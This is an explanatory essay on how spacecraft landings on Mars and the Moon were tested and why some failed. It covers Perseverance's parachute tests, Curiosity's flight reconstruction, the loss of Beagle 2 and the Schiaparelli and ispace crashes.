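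Software can run on the ground almost exactly as it will in flight, and engineers can deliberately make things fail. *Flight Systems Verification & Validation* (Giovingo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the plans for Perseverance. In one test, the team marked every non-critical device as faulty and checked that the spacecraft still landed normally. In another, they made the main computer fail just as the parachute opened. A separate landing program called Second Chance, stored in the backup computer for use only during landing, had to take over and land the rover. In a third, the team had devices send messages while the descent stage was flying away, to see whether the extra traffic disrupted the software. The team was smaller than Curiosity's and had to share its testbeds with colleagues who were preparing the rover's work on the surface.

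### The parachutes that tore

American Mars landers have used disk-gap-band parachutes, which have a cloth disc and a band separated by a gap, since the two Viking landers of 1976. NASA tested Viking's parachute at supersonic speed high above the Earth. Later missions relied on those tests, although their parachutes were larger, bore higher loads and used different materials. Muppidi, O'Farrell and colleagues (2019) write in *ASPIRE Aerodynamic Models and Flight Performance* that strength margins also shrank over the same period. Each new parachute had to pass strength tests only at low altitude and below the speed of sound. Engineers assumed that a canopy that survived a large force at low speed in dense air would survive a smaller one at supersonic speed.

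Tests for another project, the Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator, undermined that assumption. Its parachutes were about 30 metres across, with more than double the area of Curiosity's, according to JPL's *NASA's LDSD Project Completes Second Experimental Test Flight*. A balloon lifted a saucer-shaped test vehicle to about 37 km, and a rocket motor took it higher and faster. In June 2014 the parachute shredded as it opened at nearly 3,200 km/h. In JPL's *The Supreme Council of Parachute Experts*, the project's Ian Clark recalled that video showed suspension lines "all over the place", parts of the canopy starting to inflate inside out, and holes spreading through the cloth.

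The team brought in outside specialists, then reshaped and strengthened the canopy. The space journalist Leonard David reported that the new version passed two rocket-sled tests at a navy range in California. In June 2015 it opened at about Mach 2.35, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident in finding fix for test parachute failure*, but it also tore.

Muppidi and colleagues report that both parachutes failed at loads well below those they had survived in slow tests. The total force was evidently a poor measure of the stress on the cloth. JPL (2021) suggests that the worst loads came while the canopy was still inflating, whereas engineers had concentrated on the fully inflated shape. The speed of loading may matter too. JPL's *NASA Parachute Engineers Have Appetite for Destruction* describes a ground test after the first failure that was meant to apply the full load over about five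 seconds. A supersonic parachute opens in about half a second, often lopsidedly, so some strips of cloth may briefly carry far more than their share of the load. NASA could not establish the cause with confidence. JPL notes that the design methods that had failed to predict the damage had been standard for nearly 40 years.

Perseverance would need a parachute much like Curiosity's, and the evidence for that parachute's strength came from the same kind of slow test. There was some reassurance in the fact that Curiosity's parachute was smaller, had a different design, opened at a lower speed and had worked on Mars. But one success under a load of about 156 kN could not show how close the canopy had come to tearing.

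### Three flights over the Atlantic

In 2016 NASA set up the ASPIRE project to test full-size parachutes at supersonic speed. A two-stage rocket launched from Wallops Island, Virginia, carried each parachute to around 50 km, and a mortar fired it out at about 40 km on the way down. The table combines results from Muppidi and colleagues with those in *Reconstructed DGB Performance During the ASPIRE SR01 & SR02 Supersonic Flight Tests* (O'Farrell, Sonneveldt and Clark, 2018). Dynamic pressure, half the air density times the speed squared, measures how hard the oncoming air pushes.

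| Date | Parachute | Speed | Dynamic pressure | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2017 | Copy of Curiosity's, 58 kg | Mach 1.77 | 495 Pa | 144 kN |
| 31 March 2018 | Strengthened, 88 kg | Mach 1.97 | 748 Pa | 248 kN |
| 7 September 2018 | Strengthened, 88 kg | Mach 1.85 | 1,020 Pa | 300 kN |

The first flight was mainly a check on the rocket and the test method. Engineers used a parachute whose behaviour on Mars they already knew and aimed for the same load, so that an odd result would point to a problem with one of those two. They then switched to a canopy with the same shape but stronger materials.

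To predict the peak load, engineers used the formula

F = k × 2qS

where q is the dynamic pressure and S is the area of the open canopy seen from the front. The product 2qS is the momentum of the air that would pass through that area each second, and k is the fraction that becomes drag. Curiosity's landing had given a k of 0.83, and the team expected between 0.70 and 0.90. On the first flight the canopy was 15.5 metres wide, so S was 189 square metres and 2qS was 187 kN. The measured 144 kN makes k 0.77. The first load peaks on the other two flights gave almost the same value.

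On the second flight, the load peaked at 226 kN, dipped, and peaked again at 248 kN. The second peak corresponds to a k of 0.93, outside the expected range. The force oscillated about 20 times a second, close to the natural frequency of the stretchy rigging. The parachute pack had turned about 135 degrees on its way out, and the cloth had minor damage, apparently from rubbing against its bag. Engineers changed the packing and doubled the number of attachments between canopy and bag before the third flight.

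On that flight the canopy opened in 0.4 seconds and withstood 300 kN, about the weight of 30 tonnes on Earth. The nominal predicted load for Perseverance, which used the strengthened design, was 156 kN. NASA had aimed for 140 percent of the limit load, compared with the 125 percent Goddard uses for ordinary structures.

In the ASPIRE tests, the parachutes trailed behind a payload only 0.72 metres wide, while Perseverance's capsule was 4.5 metres wide and left a much broader wake. Engineers adjusted their drag model for this, but it still predicted too much drag above about Mach 1.15. It also predicted a dip in drag near the speed of sound that never appeared, apparently because only wide capsules cause one. The tests were therefore better evidence of the parachute's strength than of its drag on Mars. For drag, engineers had data from Curiosity's descent, in which the parachute trailed behind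 a capsule of the right shape.

### Curiosity's forecast and flight

Way compared Curiosity's landing with 8,001 simulated landings. He expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the simulated results were spread. He regarded differences of up to about 1.5 as good agreement and those above 3 as significant disagreement.

| Quantity | In flight | Difference, in standard deviations |
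|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 2.4 km | 0.7 |
| Peak deceleration on entry | 12.6 g | −0.5 |
| Peak deceleration under the parachute | 6.1 g | −0.8 |
| Fastest rotation under the parachute | 69° per second | 1.0 |
| Time from entry until drag reached 0.2 g | 45.9 s | −3.8 |
| Time from straightening up to firing the parachute | 19.25 s | 3.2 |
| Time spent waiting for touchdown | 9.7 s | 2.6 |

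The predicted landing area was an ellipse of about 19 by 6 km, and the real rover landed closer to the target than more than three quarters of the simulated ones. The model also handled the swinging of the capsule just after the parachute opened, a motion that had been modelled incompletely for Europe's Schiaparelli lander, which crashed in 2016.

Measuring agreement in standard deviations can make a model look more accurate than it is, though, because a wider range of predictions is more likely to include the result. *Reconstruction of the Mars Science Laboratory Parachute Performance* reports a first peak load of 153.8 kN, while the middle value from the simulations was 175.4 kN, or 14 percent too high. Overestimating the load was a safe error for the parachute's strength.

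High above Mars, Curiosity slowed down sooner than in any of the 8,001 simulation runs. The product of air density and drag must have been about 20 percent higher than expected, but which of the two was responsible could not be determined from the data. If the simulated times followed a normal curve, a time this early would occur about once in 16,000 landings, so an error in the model is a more likely explanation than bad luck. The guidance system corrected the effect within moments, and little of the braking happens at that height.

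Lower down, the capsule slowed less than expected, probably because of thin air or a tail wind. It took 2.25 seconds longer than planned to reach the speed for opening the parachute and lost another 340 metres of altitude. Curiosity had plenty of altitude to spare because its landing site, Gale Crater, is low-lying. At a higher site, the same error would have used up a larger share of the margin.

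Way considered the last surprise potentially the most dangerous. Once the rover was hanging below the descent stage, the computer ignored four of the radar's six beams because they might have locked on to the rover. The remaining two could not measure vertical speed alone, so the computer calculated it from the measured acceleration and an assumed value for gravity. That value was wrong by about 0.0044 metres per second squared, a thousandth of Mars's gravity. Over 23 seconds, an error of that size makes the calculated speed wrong by 0.1 metres per second.

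Luckily, the real gravity was weaker than assumed. The computer overestimated how fast the rover was falling and slowed it too much, so it landed at about 0.65 metres per second instead of 0.75. An equal error in the other direction would have meant landing at about 0.85, the design limit, which would have put a heavy load on the wheels and suspension. More simulation runs would not have revealed the problem, because the simulation also used a simplified gravity field. A much more detailed one was available, but nobody had fully appreciated that it mattered.

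### What Perseverance inherited

Perseverance's team started with Curiosity's software, engineering hardware and landing simulation, all of which they could now compare with a real landing. They also kept the powered descent control system but retuned it for a new navigation system, as Way, Brugarolas and colleagues (2021) note in *Reconstructed Flight Performance of the Powered Descent Guidance and Control System*. Perseverance was also heavier than Curiosity, at 1,026 kg. Curiosity's success was strong evidence that the basic method worked, but weaker evidence about the new settings.

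The new system, terrain-relative navigation, had never been used on Mars. A camera photographed the ground during the descent, and a computer matched the pictures to a stored map, worked out the lander's position and chose a safe place to land. Perseverance needed this system to land in Jezero Crater. Curiosity's flight provided no evidence about whether the matching would work, so engineers combined analysis, simulation and hardware tests in an error budget. The budget covered errors in choosing the target, estimating the lander's position and steering to the chosen spot.

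*Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perseverance landed 5 metres from its chosen point. The requirement was to land within 60 metres, and the last estimate before landing was 33 metres. The result shows that the system worked and suggests that the estimate was cautious, but one landing is not enough to establish how often the error would have been 20 or 30 metres.

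Perseverance collected more evidence for later missions than Curiosity had. In *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction*, Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues describe pressure and heat sensors on both halves of the capsule, an improved version of Curiosity's set. New cameras filmed the parachute and the sky crane. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases first-of-its-kind high-definition video of Mars rover landing* (2021), engineers spotted only minor surprises in the video. A spring that helped push off the heat shield appeared to have come loose, and the lid over the parachute came off in several pieces, which engineers had known was possible.

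## Beagle 2: a landing that left no data

Curiosity's engineers had data from the descent, so they could trace a slightly slow touchdown to an error in the assumed gravity. The team behind Beagle 2, a small British lander that tried to land on Mars on 25 December 2003, received no data.

Colin Pillinger, a planetary scientist at the Open University, conceived Beagle 2 to look for signs of past or present life, and the aerospace company Astrium built it. It travelled on Mars Express, a European Space Agency (ESA) orbiter, which released it in working order on 19 December. *Identification of the Beagle 2 lander on Mars* (Bridges, Clemmet and colleagues, 2017) reports that controllers tried 24 times over four months to reach it through two orbiters before giving up.

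### Thirty-three steps and a covered antenna

Beagle 2 had no engines and no steering. It was to enter the atmosphere at 5.6 km per second and slow down behind its heat shield until a small pilot parachute opened. The pilot parachute would then pull away the back cover and release the main parachute 2.6 km above the ground. At about 280 metres a radar would trigger the airbags. After bouncing to a stop, the lander would shed the airbags in three segments, drop about a metre to the ground, open like a pocket watch and unfold four solar panels from its lid.

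The radio antenna was in the lid, underneath the folded panels. Beagle 2 could neither transmit nor receive until all four panels had opened.

*Beagle 2* (Sims, Clemmet and Bridges, 2015) counts 33 separate tasks in the entry, descent and landing. Only the accelerometers that sensed the braking had a backup. If each task had an independent 99 percent chance of working, the whole sequence would have had a 72 percent chance of success (0.99³³). Raising that to 97 percent would have required each task to be 99.9 percent reliable. These figures exclude the panels and the antenna, which came into use after the landing.

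### Mass, money and a fixed launch date

When ESA approved Beagle 2 in November 1999, the estimated cost without instruments was £24 million. BBC News' *Report scorns Beagle 2 decision* (2005) puts the money then in place at £11 million, with private sponsors expected to supply more. By 2001 the estimate had reached £42.5 million. The launch could not be delayed because Mars Express had to leave during Mars's close approach in 2003. David Southwood, ESA's director of science, thought the total funding was adequate but came at the wrong time, according to The Register's *Final report on Beagle 2* (2004).

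The mass limit was just as tight. ESA initially allowed 60 kg for the part that would separate from Mars Express. In August 2002 the team asked for 69 kg and got no decision. Astrobiology Magazine's *Beagle 2* (2004), which reproduces parts of the team's own report, says that the project accepted the probe's mass only after delivery in March 2003, when it weighed 68.9 kg. That was 15 percent over the original limit. A NASA Goddard project is supposed to start with a mass margin larger than that, on top of the growth it expects.

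Nearly all the extra mass was in the landing system, and the airbags were the main reason that system had to change.

### A new parachute in fifteen weeks

In May 2002, a year before launch, the team learned from tests that the airbags were too weak. The supplier, ILC Dover, had made airbags for NASA's Mars landers and used the same materials and manufacturing methods for Beagle 2, but the design was new and the lander much smaller. Strengthening the airbags would have required another protective layer, and the probe had no mass or space to spare for one.

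To make the lander hit the ground more slowly, Astrium's engineers designed a parachute with 56 percent more canopy area that weighed no more than the old one and fitted into the same space. The speed of a steady fall varies inversely with the square root of the canopy's area so, other things being equal, the lander would fall at 80 percent of its former speed and the airbags would have 36 percent less energy to absorb.

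Energy Daily's *Astrium Develops New High Performance Parachute For Beagle 2* (2002) reports that the parachute took 15 weeks to develop, from the decision to form a team to a verified design. Contractors dropped test parachutes over the deserts of Arizona and California. The team also checked that the canopy would come out of its pack at up to 145 km/h, and towed a parachute behind a truck to test its strength.

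The engineers also delayed inflation of the airbags because they worried about leaks and about a chemical reaction between the airbag material and the ammonia that filled them. They lowered the pressure to make the airbags less likely to burst on impact. The team later admitted that the original arrangement would probably have ended the mission.

Only the last four of the ten airbag tests used the revised conditions, and the team judged all four successful. On their own, four successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an airbag that worked only 47 percent of the time would still pass four tests in a row about once in 20 attempts. More tests would have meant more time at expensive facilities in the United States, because Europe had none.

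### What the team left out

As time and money ran short, the team cancelled a drop test of the lander and tests of the shocks from ejecting the pilot parachute and releasing the outer shell. Engineers had subjected individual components to shocks, but checked them only before and after, not while they were operating. Such a test can miss an electrical contact that opens for an instant during the shock and then closes.

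The team tested the main parachute at low altitude, using coated fabric to imitate the effects of low pressure. Nobody tested it in air as thin as that on Mars. The team's approach was easier to defend than the slow tests of the rovers' parachutes, because Beagle 2's main parachute was to open at only 94 metres per second, well below the speed of sound. The pilot parachute, however, had to open at supersonic speed. Its design came from Huygens, an ESA probe that was still on its way to Saturn's moon Titan and had not yet used its own parachutes.

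American export rules and commercial secrecy prevented some of the team from closely examining the airbags, the gas system and the pilot parachute, which all came from suppliers in the United States.

### The inquiry and Pillinger's reply

In February 2004 ESA and the British government set up a commission of inquiry under René Bonnefoy, ESA's inspector general. Times Higher Education's *Lessons learnt from Beagle 2 and plans to implement recommendations* (2004) reprints the official statement from that May. The commission found a few credible causes but no single technical failure it could confidently blame. It put more weight on organisational problems that had raised the risk.

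The most important problem was that ESA had managed Beagle 2 as one of Mars Express's scientific instruments. ESA builds the spacecraft for such missions, while member countries usually pay for the instruments and are responsible for them. But Beagle 2 was a spacecraft in its own right, with its own computer, power supply, heat shield and parachutes. The commission called the decision to treat it as an instrument a "fundamental error" and thought that managing such a spacecraft was probably beyond a university-led group. It also concluded that ESA should not have confirmed Beagle 2's selection, because ESA's expert reviewers had made full funding a condition.

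In 2000, ESA asked NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to review the project. According to The Space Review's *A different kind of openness*, the reviewers said the lander could work but was very risky and had no redundancy, and that the project's management needed fixing. ESA never set up a programme to carry out their recommendations.

The commission made 19 recommendations. It wanted future landers to start with robust margins and the money to maintain them. It asked for shock tests of the complete probe and realistic deployment tests, with enough time to do them properly. It also wanted future probes to transmit at least minimal measurements and health data during entry and descent. Several other recommendations addressed specific suspected failures, such as the heat shield striking the lander after release or the back cover colliding with the main parachute.

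Pillinger told Rob Coppinger of Flight International that the collision with the heat shield was a "red herring". He thought thin air was the only cause for which anyone had data. He argued that a dust storm had warmed the atmosphere and made it expand. In thinner air the probe would have slowed later, so its parachutes and airbags would have opened too close to the ground or not at all. He responded to the criticism of the management by saying that Britain should then be given a space agency.

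He was right that data existed. SpaceDaily reported that instruments on Mars Express had found signs of unusually low atmospheric density, and measurements from NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, also disagreed with the team's model of the atmosphere. But these readings could not show that thin air had destroyed Beagle 2. The thin-air theory had the most evidence partly because it was the easiest to investigate, since other spacecraft could measure the atmosphere, while a burst airbag would have left no trace detectable at the time.

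The commission had already judged the atmosphere "not a probable failure mode", but that judgement was in the full report, which ESA and the British government kept confidential. They published it in February 2005, after the magazine New Scientist requested it under Britain's new Freedom of Information Act.

### Five kilometres from the centre

A smaller search area and a high-resolution camera made it possible to find the lander. In 2004 analysts used better data on the path of Mars Express to recalculate where Beagle 2 should have come down, which reduced the search ellipse from 174 by 106 km to 57 by 7.6 km, about a fortieth of the area. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter reached Mars in 2006 with a camera, HiRISE, whose pixels each cover 25 to 30 centimetres of ground.

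Michael Croon, a former member of the Mars Express operations team, requested pictures of a gap in the image coverage, and in November 2014 he pointed out a possible lander in one of them. Searchers had overlooked the same object in an earlier, dustier image. ESA's *Beagle-2 lander found on Mars* (2015) places the lander about 5 km from the centre of the expected landing area.

The object's shape is much better evidence of a soft landing than its position, since a probe that crashed might also have come down nearby. Bridges and colleagues describe a flat, bright object about 1.5 metres across with several lobes, whereas the closed lander was 0.66 metres wide. The lander was supposed to open only after it had come to rest and shed its airbags. If even one panel is open, the parachutes and airbags must have worked well enough for the lander to survive, and its surface software must have started.

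The table compares suspicions that Southwood and the Beagle 2 team listed in 2004 with what the images imply.

| Suspicion in 2004 | After the discovery |
|---|---|
| Thin air made the parachutes open too late | The lander did not crash, whatever the air density |
| The heat shield or back cover tangled with the parachute | Very unlikely, since the lander is intact |
| An airbag failed | A complete failure is very unlikely, but a leak is possible |
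| Airbags or parachute wrapped around the lander | It was free enough to open, but a segment may have blocked a panel |
| The electronics failed | They worked at first, but may have failed during deployment |

Suspicion has therefore shifted from the descent to the last few steps. Sims, Beagle 2's former mission manager, told BBC News' *Beagle2* that any cause was "pure speculation". He suggested that a heavy bounce may have bent the structure, whose panels had little clearance, or that a leaking airbag may not have moved far enough away. In either case, the landing system would have contributed to the loss without causing a crash. The cancelled drop test might have shown how well the panels opened after a jolt.

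### How many panels opened

Even this account depends on details too small for HiRISE to resolve, because the whole lander is less than eight pixels across. In 2015 ESA thought that only one to three of the four panels had opened. That would explain the silence, since the last panel would still cover the antenna.

In 2016 Sims and a group at De Montfort University tried to count the open panels from their reflections. They built a 3D computer model of the lander, tilted it and opened its panels in different ways, and compared the simulated glints with real images taken at several sun angles. Astronomy Now's *Did a failed solar panel block Beagle 2’s antenna?* reports that three open panels gave the best match. Four also matched closely if the lander was tilted differently, and Sims told Astronomy that the team could not tell which was right.

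If all four panels opened fully, the antenna was uncovered and something else kept Beagle 2 from communicating, such as damage to the antenna system. Bridges and colleagues favour an incomplete deployment but leave both possibilities open. ESA had reported that the main parachute lay near the lander, but Bridges and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for it.

They conclude that the engineering was "basically sound". Several of them had worked on Beagle 2. Their verdict fits the descent system better than the lander as a whole, though one soft landing cannot show how much margin the airbags had. Airbus, which had absorbed Astrium, was more critical. In its *Mars Surface Platform Capabilities Study (MSPC) Executive Summary* (2021), it names two "fundamental design flaws": the covered antenna, and the lander's reliance on its battery until the panels opened, which gave it little time to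 recover from a fault.

### What a transmitter would have told them

For eleven years after the landing attempt, engineers had almost no evidence about which parts of Beagle 2 had worked. If data sent during the descent and landing had shown that the parachutes had opened and that the lander had come to rest, investigators could have concentrated in 2004 on the lid, the panels and the antenna. Identifying the jammed panel would also have required a radio that worked before the panels opened.

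The team had considered a descent transmitter, but no spacecraft would have been in position to receive its signal. Mars Express was about to enter orbit, and NASA was preparing for the arrival of its rovers. The large radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England was facing away from Mars. Telemetry would therefore have required a different plan for the whole mission, as well as more mass. It would not have helped Beagle 2 land, so a team struggling to save mass had little incentive to press for it.

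The delay also made it harder to learn from the mission. Airbus notes that the project's lessons were written on the assumption that the lander had crashed. By 2021 the company also had trouble using the old engineering records, because most of the computer models no longer ran on current software and many analyses did not include the assumptions needed to judge them. Much of the remaining knowledge was in the memories of retired engineers.

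Airbus used what it could recover to design a successor with antennas on the outside, so that they could work before anything unfolded. It would send 2 kilobits of data per second to an orbiter during descent and store the full measurements for later. By then, ESA required its landers to have radio contact during descent. Paolo Ferri, its head of operations, had explained why to BBC News in 2014: "You're allowed to fail so long as you know why you failed." ESA's next Mars lander, Schiaparelli, crashed in 2016, but it transmitted data during its descent.

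## Schiaparelli: an incomplete parachute model and an unchecked sensor

Engineers received only 8 kilobits of data per second from Schiaparelli during its descent because they had planned to collect the full record after landing. The data they received was still enough to trace the crash to about one second when a working sensor gave its maximum reading.

ESA built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before it sent a rover there. The capsule was 2.4 metres wide and weighed 577 kg when it left its mother ship, the Trace Gas Orbiter. A heat shield was to do most of the braking, then a 12-metre parachute and finally nine small rocket engines would slow the lander further. About 2 metres above the ground, the engines would stop and the lander would drop onto its crushable base. ESA's inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, chaired the inquiry into the crash. The times below come from the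 public version of its report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | The lander | The computer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Enters the atmosphere | Correct |
| 14:45:23 | Fires out its parachute | Correct |
| About a second later | Rocks rapidly as the parachute inflates | Orientation becomes wrong by about 165° |
| 14:46:03 | Drops its heat shield | Almost upside down |
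| 14:46:19 | Switches on its radar, which works correctly | Below the ground |
| 14:46:49 | Releases its parachute and back cover | Below the ground |
| 14:46:51 to 14:46:54 | Fires its engines, then stops them about 3.7 km up | Below the ground |
| 14:47:28 | Hits the ground at about 150 metres per second | Landed |

### From a rocking lander to a negative altitude

The lander's inertial measurement unit measured acceleration and used gyroscopes to measure rotation. The computer tracked the lander's orientation by starting from the direction of the Sun, measured before entry, and adding up the rotations from the gyroscopes. An error at any moment therefore stayed in the estimate for the rest of the descent.

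*ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gyroscopes could measure up to about 187.5 degrees per second. Above that rate the unit raised a "saturation flag", and while the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the limit. The lander was actually rocking back and forth about 2.5 times a second. For a smooth swing, the peak rate is 2π times the frequency times the angle to either side, so a swing of 187.5/(2π × 2.5), or about 12 degrees each way, is enough to reach the limit. Each swing back nearly cancelled the swing before it.

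The size of the error depended on how long the saturation flag stayed set. Engineers believed it lasted 15 milliseconds. At the sensor's limit of 187.5 degrees per second, that would have added at most 2.8 degrees of error, which changes the calculated altitude of an upright lander at 4 km by about 5 metres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the saturation lasted about a second. A steady turn at the limit for a full second would give an error of 187.5 degrees. The board put the error at about 165 degrees, and the lander's real motion during that second probably explains most of the difference.

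The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To turn this distance into an altitude, the computer multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar range of 4 km became an altitude of about −3.9 km.

The software detected that, for more than five seconds, the changes in altitude and speed it derived from the radar disagreed with those from the inertial unit. Its designers had expected any such conflict to come from a faulty radar. But they had reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so they programmed the software to accept the radar data after a time limit, even if the conflict persisted. The software then combined correct distances with an incorrect orientation, and no check tested whether the result was plausible.

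Every later step followed from the negative altitude. The computer was programmed to release the parachute below a certain height, so it released it immediately. It was also programmed to stop the engines when the lander's energy, the sum of a height term and a speed term, fell below a threshold. At −3.9 km and 75 metres per second, the energy per kilogram is 3.71 × (−3,900) + 75²/2, or about −11,700 joules, so the computer stopped the engines as soon as the control logic allowed. They had run for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander switched on its surface systems while it was still falling.

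Investigators also considered whether the inertial unit had been faulty, but the lander really had been rocking as fast as the unit measured. The unit sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also registered the rocking. The rotation calculated from their readings matched the gyroscopes' readings, and tests of the unit under violent motion found no fault.

### How the checks missed it

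The board named four root causes. Engineers had underestimated how violently the parachute could move the lander. The saturation flag lasted too long, and the software handled it badly. The designers had not done enough analysis of how the system would cope with faults and surprises. The project had accepted the inertial unit from its supplier without recording how long the flag lasted.

ESA had only one tool that could check the whole landing in advance, a computer simulator. NASA's Mars programme requires at least two. The simulator's parachute model did not include the pulsing of the canopy's area that occurs at supersonic speed, and the board found that this pulsing alone could explain the unexpected rotation. The model also left out the parachute's sideways movement as it inflated. In the model, the canopy's position when it began to fill depended on the capsule's attitude when the mortar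 fired, but in NASA's experience the two are unrelated.

In March 2013, three years before Schiaparelli's launch, engineers at NASA and JPL published the parachute models they had used for Curiosity. After the crash, JPL ran its own simulations of Schiaparelli's parachute, and a significant number of cases exceeded the gyroscope's limit. The board concluded from these simulations, wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights that saturation of the gyroscope was to be expected.

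A test bench with real electronics gave engineers another chance to check the flight software, but its parachute model had the same omission as the simulator's. Engineers used the bench's inertial unit only to check its wiring and the signs of its signals. They could not feed it a simulated motion and see how the guidance software responded, so they never tested the sensor and the software together under stress.

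The third chance came when the supplier delivered the unit, but nobody measured the flag's duration then or later tested how the unit behaved in saturation. The prime contractor, Thales Alenia Space Italy, wrote its own mathematical model of the unit for the simulator, and the supplier did not formally validate it. If that model used the assumed duration of 15 milliseconds, even a simulated landing with extreme rocking would have looked harmless.

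ESA software specialists found that the flight software had behaved as specified, even reproducing a sign error that came from an incomplete requirement. The sign error did not affect the outcome, because a large attitude error in either direction would have caused the crash. The software had been verified against its requirements, but the assumptions behind them had never been validated.

### Random runs and worst cases

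Pre-flight Monte Carlo runs had shown that the lander might rotate at more than 150 degrees per second. The sensor's limit was only 25 percent higher. NASA Goddard uses the same margin for structures, where engineers understand the loads fairly well, but the board judged it clearly inadequate for a parachute opening at supersonic speed. Since nobody expected faster rotation, nobody treated saturation as a danger to plan for.

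An invented example shows why more runs would not have helped. Suppose the simulated peak rates follow a normal curve with an average of 80 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 20. About two runs in 10,000 exceed 150, and fewer than one in 10 million exceeds 187.5. Now suppose that the pulsing canopy, which the model omits, multiplies every rate by 1.8. The average becomes 144 and the standard deviation 36, so about one landing in nine exceeds 187.5 and saturates the sensor. A million runs of the original model would estimate its small saturation risk more precisely, but they would not reveal the larger risk because they would all omit the pulsing.

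The board called Monte Carlo analysis the state of the art, but argued that its results "become meaningless" if one important model is unrepresentative, so engineers also need a worst-case analysis. It said they should first change each input by a fixed amount and record the effect on the rotation rate, to find out which inputs matter most. One such input was the angle between the parachute's line and the capsule's axis just after inflation. The board thought this angle had probably exceeded 8 or 9 degrees, enough to saturate the gyroscope. If engineers had worked backwards from the sensor's limit before launch to find the angle that would saturate it, they could have asked parachute specialists whether that angle was realistic.

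Worst-case analysis cannot cover an omitted effect either, so the board asked engineers to look for influential effects they had not yet listed. For the later rover mission, it also proposed pulling on the simulated lander with a simple oscillating force that changes in strength and direction. This tests whether the guidance software can keep working through violent motion, whatever the cause, so the force need not represent the physics of a canopy correctly.

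### Which sensor to believe

The board recommended several checks that would have flagged the error at once. An altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second, and an upside-down lander cannot receive radar echoes from the ground beneath it.

A check helps only if the software has something better to do when the check fails. The board believed that Schiaparelli could still have landed after the gyroscope error, because the radar had four beams and could have measured the lander's tilt. Aboudan and colleagues did essentially this calculation after the crash. They fitted a flat surface to the four distances measured at 14:46:38 and obtained an altitude of 4,756 metres and a tilt of 4.9 degrees. Readings from ten seconds earlier gave 5,544 metres, so the lander was falling at about 79 metres per second. The researchers had time and hindsight, and the ground there happened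 to be flat, but the computer had the readings about ten seconds before it released the parachute.

Software that discards suspicious readings can cause a crash too. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace was trying to land its first HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon when the lander crossed a crater rim and its measured altitude jumped by about 3 km. ispace (2023) explains that the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on. Engineers had added this filter to protect against a broken altimeter. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, while it was still about 5 km up. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater* reports that the company's simulations had not properly included the terrain along the route.

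In both landers the altimeter was right, and the estimate the software compared it with was wrong. Schiaparelli's designers doubted the radar but had the software use it anyway, without checking the orientation estimate. ispace's filter rejected the altimeter's readings and kept the wrong estimate. When two measurements disagree, software needs a third piece of evidence to choose between them, such as a terrain map, another sensor or the fact that one of the values is physically impossible.

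ispace's next lander, RESILIENCE, showed that an altimeter can also be the part that fails. ispace (2025) traced its crash on 6 June 2025 to an anomaly in the laser range finder. Contact ended 193 metres above the surface, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, with the lander still moving at 42 metres per second. If it was heading straight down, it was less than five seconds from impact. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) says that the software corrections from 2023 had worked and that the company had narrowed the hardware fault to four possible causes. The range finder was also a different model from the one on the first lander, whose maker had discontinued it, as jatan.space notes. The earlier flight therefore offered little evidence about the new device.

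Three months earlier, the American company Intuitive Machines had landed its Athena spacecraft on its side near the Moon's south pole. The company named noisy laser altimeter readings as one of the causes.

### What a soft landing would have hidden

The board and ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, both said that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and the other root causes would probably never have been found. The board could not be sure of a safe landing because the lander still had to complete its rocket-powered descent and final drop, and the crash prevented it from demonstrating either.

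The rover mission was to inherit much of Schiaparelli's guidance design, its radar and a parachute model based on the old one. If Schiaparelli had landed successfully, engineers could have cited the landing as evidence for all three. They would also have had little reason to check how the rover's inertial unit behaved when saturated, even though it was a different unit from Schiaparelli's.

The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of Schiaparelli's parachute. The board found that this test would not have exposed a likely cause of the failure, although the drop test cancelled for Beagle 2 might have done so for that mission. Schiaparelli's test would have taken place below the speed of sound. The uneven parachute forces grow steeply above Mach 1.4 and become severe at Mach 2, and the parachute opened at about Mach 2.05. Only a supersonic test, like those NASA began in 2017 for Perseverance,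 could have reproduced these forces.

A much smaller test would have exposed the problem with the flag: turning the inertial unit faster than its limit and timing how long the flag stayed set. Engineers did test such a unit beyond its range after the crash, so the test was possible.

Shortages of money and time help explain the gaps. The project was constantly short of funds. It dropped its backup electronics partway through, and the lander flew with only one inertial unit. Launch windows to Mars come only every 26 months, and the board thought pressure to meet the 2016 window had encouraged shortcuts in planning for faults.

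### Rosalind Franklin's parachutes

Schiaparelli was meant to prepare for the Rosalind Franklin rover, which ESA and Russia planned to launch in 2020 with a Russian landing platform. The rover needs two main parachutes. ESA's *ExoMars parachute progress* (2019) says that the first, 15 metres across, opens on Mars at about 1,700 km/h. The second, 35 metres across, opens some 20 seconds later at about 400 km/h. Small pilot parachutes pull both from their bags.

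The large parachute worked in 2018, when a helicopter dropped it from 1.2 km. In May 2019 a balloon carried the full set to 29 km, where the air is nearly as thin as on Mars, and both main canopies were damaged. Engineers modified the parachutes and bags and tested the large one again in August. ESA's *ExoMars parachute testing continues* (2019) reports that this canopy was damaged before it could inflate, and that the test capsule came down under its pilot parachute alone.

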